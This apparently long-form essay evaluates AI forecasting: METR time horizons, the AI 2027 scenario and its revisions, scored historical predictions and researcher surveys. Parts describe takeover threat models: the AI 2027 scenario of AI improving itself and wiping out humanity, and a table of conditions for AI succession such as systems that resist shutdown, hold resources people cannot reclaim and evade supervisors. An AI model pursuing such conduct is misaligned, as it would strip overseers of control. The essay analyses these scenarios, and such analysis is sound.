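Many forecasters avoid judging anybody's motives by starting from measurements. They plot a quantity against time, fit a line and extend it beyond the data to read off a date, assuming that whatever produced the trend will continue. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months, so a forecaster can calculate a date from the doubling time without knowing why the quantity grows, but can't then say what would make it stop.

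### Transistors, accelerating returns and growth eras

Moore's law is the usual example of an extrapolation that worked. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and it roughly held for decades. Keeping up that pace took ever more researchers, so anyone who extends the law assumes that customers will keep paying for them.

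Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends the pattern to AI. Armstrong and colleagues describe part of his reasoning as an outside view, in which AI should grow exponentially because it belongs in the same group as hard drives, network capacity and pixels per dollar, which have all grown along curves like Moore's. They remark that forecasters who group examples like this rarely justify the grouping. This gap is serious here because hard drive capacity has grown enormously without a matching rise in the quality of what people store.

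Hanson looked much further back, treating the growth of the brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions. He used the series to predict when the next one would come and how fast the economy would then grow. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Hanson expects AI, probably in the form of emulated brains, to cause another jump. A jump in the same range would give an economy that doubles every three to twelve weeks, but two jumps are a very small sample from which to predict a third.

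Armstrong and colleagues devised a test for such patterns, the counterfactual resiliency check, in which the user imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the pattern would still have held. Hanson's series does badly on this check. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few places and shifted the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, probably a slower one, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have begun one later. If the past dates could easily have been different, they are a poor guide to the next one.

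Moore's law does better when checked against possible changes to history. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to think of anything that would reliably have broken it, provided that technological civilization survived. If someone argues that it needed a free market, the check has exposed a hidden assumption. They offer the check to find out where people disagree, not to rule models out. Passing it doesn't mean that a trend will last. A healthy child's growth between five and ten would survive most changes to history, but extrapolating it would give the wrong height at forty.

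### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters mostly use the time horizon to measure what AI can do, because transistor counts and economic growth don't measure it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it.

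METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on each task, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally it fits a curve, which in simplified form is

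P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR first measured GPT-5, its horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed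 results on the rest.

The first four rows of the table below come from figures that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a calculation error.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
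| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks left. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model passes nearly every task, METR's results would look much the same whether the model's horizon was 20 hours or 200.

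The choice of tasks also matters at the lower end. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Sarma and colleagues find the same shortage of hard questions across the field, where scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but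 the models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. The horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4 to go from 16 hours to a working month, which takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). Going from 16 hours to a working year takes about 7. The dates depend on the doubling time, which METR measured as 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months.

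| Doubling time | From March 2026 to a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months (January 2027) | about 20 months (late 2027) |
| 4 months | about 13.5 months (spring 2027) | about 28 months (mid-2028) |
| 196 days | about 22 months (around the start of 2028) | about 45 months (end of 2029) |

The starting point is as uncertain as the speed. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings, more than the whole projected increase from 16 hours to a month. An employer who needs work done correctly four times in five must also wait longer. If β is 1, the extra wait is two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate.

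Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems. For AI, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from this easy stretch, because GPT-4o, released in May of that year, had a horizon of only about six minutes. But growth stayed fast after that stretch. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months.

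Cautious extrapolation has failed too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

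METR's trend does less well than Moore's law on the resiliency check. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration began around the release of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. If developers had found this technique two years later, the trend would look different. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are hard to verify. Part of the gain may also be temporary, because developers can shift computing power into this kind of training only until it takes up most of their budget. The spending behind the trend is a firmer basis for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and the measured relation between computing power and performance carry predictive information.

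### The same measure on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most real work has neither, and agents succeed at it less often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at tasks from OpenAI's own research. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

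Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That horizon is far below 16 hours, but it doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but this result is unreliable because it extrapolates the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data.

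The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. He is right about the overestimate, but whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate chosen. A company that checks every result may need only 50%, while one that lets an agent act unsupervised needs far more than 80%.

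### *AI 2027*

Most extrapolations end with a date, but *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also describes events month by month. A team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, projected trends in computing power and coding ability and estimated how much AI would then speed up AI research. In the scenario, AI automates coding in 2027, improves itself and reaches superintelligence late that year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* summarises the worse outcome, in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030 to make room for its own infrastructure.

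The same newspaper quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejected the dates but thought the scenario started a useful discussion. Marcus doesn't identify a mistaken step in that remark. A more specific problem is that the authors must use judgement to predict a real-world event from a measured horizon.

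Their later model shows how much this matters. It predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To make that prediction, they had to decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they began to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

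They also acknowledge strong disagreement about whether doubling times will shorten. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon goes from 16 hours to a working year in 21 months and becomes infinite after 40 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, reaching a working year takes 28 months. METR found that steady doubling fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. But people produced that trend, and a model that speeds up its own development could depart from it.

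The scenario contains dated predictions, so its authors could grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%. That is a small error for a forecast of this kind. But they were grading their own work, and only the opening chapter, which mostly continued existing trends. The grades are almost no evidence for or against the later chapters, in which AI takes over research and then the world.

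Meanwhile their dates moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence in late 2027 in the scenario; their own expectations were somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 in the group's model; Kokotajlo himself said around 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
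| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

In January 2026 newspapers reported the December revision as a postponement of doom. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since reversed it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mostly because of a METR report on Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August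 model had given this less than a 4% chance.

The evidence for such a large revision is thin. Anthropic redacted the most important data, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also admit that they don't yet know why their model failed. They still used it to produce one of their new dates, February 2027, after discarding every simulated future that didn't match the new figure of 1.7, which left only rare runs with extreme settings. If that figure is too high, or the model went wrong for some other reason, there is no special reason to trust those runs. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

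The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can greatly shift the date of an event. The authors' own central dates illustrate this, having moved by several years within twelve months. Their forecasts are good evidence that rapid automation of AI research by 2028 is possible, but they give little support for any particular year.

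### From long tasks to a successor

If the middle row of the projection is right and AI systems complete month-long programming projects by spring 2027, that would strongly support part of the replacement claim, but not all of it, because, as METR explains, most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no score that a computer can calculate. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its human times also reflect how long a task takes a newcomer to a project rather than an employee who knows it well.

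To take humanity's place, a machine population would have to do much more than complete long tasks, including meeting several conditions that a task benchmark doesn't test.

| What a successor would need | What happens in a task benchmark | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control of resources | People provide the computing power and set a limit on its use | AI systems that hold money, chips or land which no person can take back |
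| Physical upkeep | Technicians keep the power on and replace broken machines | Power stations, mines and chip factories that run and repair themselves |
| Independence from people | A person starts each run and can end it | AI systems that go on operating after their owners try to shut them down |
| Aims that last | The run ends when the task does | AI systems that pursue the same aim for years and pass it on to later models |
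| Success against opposition | Nobody tries to stop the agent | AI systems that keep their position when governments and companies act against them |

Progress on long tasks may help with some of these, since an agent that can manage a month-long software project may also be better at running a factory or evading its supervisors. But the rates of progress could be very different, because factories take years to build however good the software is. Engineers could measure physical independence directly, for example by recording how long a power station and its suppliers can operate without human labour. A few years of these measurements would give forecasters a trend much more closely related to succession than the trend in the length of programming tasks that agents can complete.

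## How earlier forecasts turned out

METR first published its time horizons in 2025, so its trend has a short record. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. These old forecasts can help readers decide how far to trust new ones, if someone has collected them fairly and scored them strictly.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched for published predictions about AI and found 257, made between 1950 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. Armstrong took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave a 50% chance by then.

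Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. Leaving out dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant for anyone to disprove during the forecaster's career. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

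The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had arrived at a date. An expert who offered an argument or a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The predicted dates still vary as much as before, but the figures of 26 and 27 years are not evidence that expertise makes no difference.

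Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Researchers who aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions. Other AI researchers did so in 27% of theirs, and people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists in 13%. Half of this last group's predictions were for more than 75 years away. The groups are small, and the figures don't show whether working on AGI makes people optimistic or optimists choose to work on it.

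Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. This left 65 predictions in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Among those made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The forecaster's age had almost no connection with the predicted waiting time.

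AI Impacts found a second problem, which concerns failed predictions. By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala observed that these predictions looked much like the whole set, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the resemblance doesn't show this. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2012, six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of those were for ten years, two for twenty and one for thirty, even though the full set was evenly split. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time spans, on average, than the full set. If they don't, forecasting habits must have changed.

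AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, which is some evidence that people were not learning much from events. Six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the median answer was fifty years when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s. His form offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the true median may have been lower. The field's early reputation for overconfidence may come partly from the few people who made public predictions.

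All 15 predictions also failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. The failures rule out the early dates but provide little evidence about the later ones. Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed will be a failure, even if some of the remaining predictions are exactly right.

### Why the task defeats experts

Some experts are very good at what they do, and others hardly outperform beginners. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers disagreed about expertise because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, in which experts judge behaviour, while researchers who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce Shanteau's list of the features that make experts reliable or unreliable.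 The last column of the table below applies the list to AI timelines.

| Experts do well when | Experts do badly when | Forecasting the date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | It changes | AI methods change constantly |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour | The date depends on both machines and the people who fund and regulate them |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree | They disagree about what counts as human-level |
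| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable | It may need discoveries that nobody has made |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique | The event happens once |
| They get feedback | They get none | They may wait decades for it |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective judgement | They can measure trends, but must judge what level is enough |
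| They can break the problem into parts | They can't | They can, though many don't |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare | Aids were rare in 2012, though a few models now exist |

Only the tolerance of errors clearly favours the forecaster. The lack of feedback is the most serious problem. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that even quick feedback is accurate only when the task is predictable. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2000 could remain confident in their own expertise for thirty years before the prediction was tested.

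Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from putting more work and money into a problem, and people can often predict it well, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Insight is an unexpected new idea. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because the proof may need an idea that nobody has had. Many forecasters in the database assumed, mostly without arguing for it, that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, which treats the whole problem as grind.

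Forecasters can do better by breaking the problem into parts and making short-range predictions that they can check, as *AI 2027* did.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts faced a harder test than most because he described particular years in detail. Armstrong and colleagues extracted 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers each judged at least ten of them in random order, making 531 judgements in all. They accepted a statement if it had come true by 2011. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements.

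| Judgement | Statements about 2009 | Statements about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

Another group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that they rated 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues trust this result less because that group did not judge the statements in random order.

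Kurzweil judged his own record very differently. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, reports that Kurzweil called 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. He called three partly correct, two about ten years early and one simply wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gave him 94%. A later count gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%.

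Much of the gap comes from vague words. A forecaster who decides after the event what "common" means can rarely be wrong. Kurzweil predicted that glasses would project images into people's eyes, and defended this by saying that some such devices existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that people would commonly use translation software on the telephone, but he defended that forecast by pointing to a few apps released at the end of 2009. He also counted three-dimensional chips as common when, on Rennie's evidence, they were still a niche product.

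Kurzweil's predictions tended to combine several claims. One prediction was that people would harvest the spare capacity of computers on the internet, creating virtual supercomputers with the power of a human brain. Each added claim makes a prediction less likely to be true, so a forecaster with a good general picture can score badly by adding detail. Armstrong and colleagues think some of his predictions failed for this reason, but they still call his result for 2009 impressive.

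Splitting a prediction into parts can make the forecaster look more accurate. Kurzweil wrote that long-distance travel would use intelligent roads while most local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but thought the second only trivially true. Counted separately, the two halves give him one success out of two, and the success is for predicting that most local roads would not change. Predictions can also depend on one another. Several of his predictions for 2019 assumed that virtual reality would be everywhere, so they failed together. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide to his accuracy, and judging how much skill they show would require scores for other people's predictions from 1999.

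Kurzweil's defenders often say that he was early rather than wrong. His predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029 if he is always about ten years early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. Individual bloggers have gone through these predictions, but no panel seems to have rescored them since 2020. In 2020, a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that several software predictions, including live captions and translation in ordinary conversation, had only recently come true, while chips made of carbon nanotubes were still far off.

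Most technologies stay in use once they arrive, so the share of Kurzweil's predictions that have come true should rise over time whether or not his method is sound. A prediction that comes true late is therefore weak evidence for his method. Some predictions may also come true for unrelated reasons. For example, he expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote by 2019, which was false until the 2020 pandemic closed offices and schools.

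Kurzweil's prediction about driverless cars was partly too early and partly wrong. Rennie listed self-piloting cars among the things Kurzweil had expected by 2009. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions of his own in 2018 and promised to track them for 32 years. In a 2026 review, he does not count a taxi as driverless if a safety driver sits in front. He reports that Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 but pulled back from driving on freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents. The cars came more than a decade late, and first to the local streets that Kurzweil had expected to stay conventional.

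The delay matters because the date was Kurzweil's main contribution. He says he began studying technological trends because businesses so often fail through bad timing. A company that relied on his dates for driverless cars would have run out of money long before 2025.

### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The best-known early forecast of AI came from four researchers with excellent credentials: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. In 1955 they proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months.

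Armstrong and colleagues call the 1955 Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate, but they think a careful reader at the time would have found it the most reliable estimate available. Its organisers included Shannon, who had founded information theory, and Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer. Their plan broke the problem into parts, as Shanteau's list recommends. But they assumed that what people find easy would also be easy for machines. Computers could already do difficult calculations, so understanding a sentence of English seemed achievable. The proposal also implied that intelligence requires little of what a brain does, since the 701 had only about nine kilobytes of memory.

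In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had still not mastered any of the tasks the Dartmouth group had set out. That judgement is now out of date, since language models write fluent English and do part of the work of AI research. The Dartmouth group badly underestimated the time and effort needed, but was right that machines could learn to use language.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He had noticed that early successes led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and he expected this cycle to continue. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, because people rely on context and on unconscious processes that no programmer knew how to write down. Armstrong and colleagues find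 these predictions astonishingly good for 1965 and note that he was often right for the right reasons.

But Dreyfus went further and suggested that computers might be close to their limit. He wrote that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers would have to think about non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Dreyfus foresaw the difficulties of the next few decades, but he did not foresee that researchers would find ways round them.

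In 1965 a sensible reader would have trusted the computer scientists over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong about the pace of progress. Armstrong and colleagues think the computer scientists should have been less certain and should have checked whether the cycle Dreyfus described was continuing. They don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, who are usually mistaken. Dreyfus, too, should have been less certain of his claim that computers were near their limit.

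### Forecasts that expected too little

More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI, at least on tests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Participants predicted what the best AI scores on four tests would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. Its creators had written that scores were rising only very slowly as models got larger, and that substantial progress would need new algorithms.

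Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, says that progress on the MATH benchmark was much faster than forecasters predicted. They expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system scored 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed fast to Steinhardt. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Their forecasts were close on a test of video recognition, and slightly too optimistic on recognising images altered to fool the system.

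The forecasters' record on MATH depended on timing as well as judgement. The best result came out on the last day that counted. If it had come out a day later, the best score for June 2022 would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Prizes were also small, about $20 per participant per question, and the site limited how wide a range people could enter. But these conditions don't fully explain the low forecasts, since independent forecasters who used other software and earned much more also expected slower progress.

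Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compares his July 2022 predictions with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, a little above the middle. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were slightly better than his. Hypermind's participants missed on MMLU again. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although, as Steinhardt pointed out, combining two methods that already existed should have given about 74%. Two results are too few to prove skill, but checking forecasts against results every June provides some of the feedback that experts need.

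By 2025, forecasters were both overestimating and underestimating AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions that 421 people made around the start of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
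|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (breaking into computer systems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

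Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure would still have raised most of their forecasts to no more than about $19 billion. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They predicted test results better, perhaps because they had good data on tests and much less on AI's effects in the wider world.

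People who expected machines to surpass workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as those who gave later dates. Two people can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when that will happen, and a good record of predicting test scores is little help in deciding whose date is more likely.

### What a poor record justifies

Armstrong and Sotala conclude from the record of AI forecasts that anybody who gives a date for human-level AI should be much less certain of it. Even if forecasters have usually been wrong, the record doesn't support the conclusion that human-level AI is unlikely.

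Greater uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI is 20 years away, with a 90% chance that it takes between 10 and 40 years. She then learns that forecasters like her have been far too confident, and widens her 90% range to between 5 and 80 years. If she uses a bell curve on a scale that treats each doubling of the wait as an equal step, her best guess is still 20 years, but the chance that AI arrives within 10 years rises from 5% to about 21%. The chance that it takes more than 40 years rises by the same amount.

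Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so they give a forecaster no single correction to apply to her best guess. The Dartmouth group and Kurzweil expected too much too soon, while Dreyfus and the participants in Steinhardt's contest expected too little. The direction of the error may depend on what was being forecast. Recent underestimates mostly concern test scores, and the old overestimates mostly concern what machines would do in the world. If that pattern holds, machines will keep reaching high test scores earlier than forecast, but the practical effects will be late. The revenue figures for 2025 are an exception to this pattern.

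None of these scores tests the successor claim. The database covers forecasts of human-level AI, and Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines is not due until 2099. The scores may give the forecaster a reason to widen her range, but they are not evidence about whether people would lose control of human-level AI.

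## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

Several groups have asked AI researchers and people with good forecasting records how likely a loss of control is. But none of the best-known surveys included a question about whether machines will take humanity's place, so anyone who cites them for or against the successor claim is relying on answers to a different question.

### The nearest questions

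| Event in the question | How it could happen without succession | How succession could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | People could own the machines and direct them | Machines could dominate while still needing people for some work, as Butler expected |
| Machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | Employers could go on hiring people, since the question is only about what is feasible | The same |
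| AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | A terrorist could use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, and the machines would then stop for lack of maintenance | People could merge with machines or live comfortably under them, which a respondent might not call severe |
| AI causes human extinction | The same | People could survive without control |

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers. In the scenario closest to the monitoring claim, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, and 73% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 47% for the scenario closest to the replacement claim, in which automation leaves most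 people economically powerless. In the scenario closest to the successor claim, AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions. It ranked tenth by the share of respondents who chose extreme concern. These answers aren't probabilities, since people can worry about something because they expect it or because it would be terrible.

Surveys about AI "catastrophes" often count events that fall far short of succession. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold without threatening humanity's survival.

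### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17% of those it contacted, and in 2023, 2,778 took part, or 15%. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After excluding people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

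Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate the same for every occupation. Both groups ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. The table shows the year by which each event had an estimated 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
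| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
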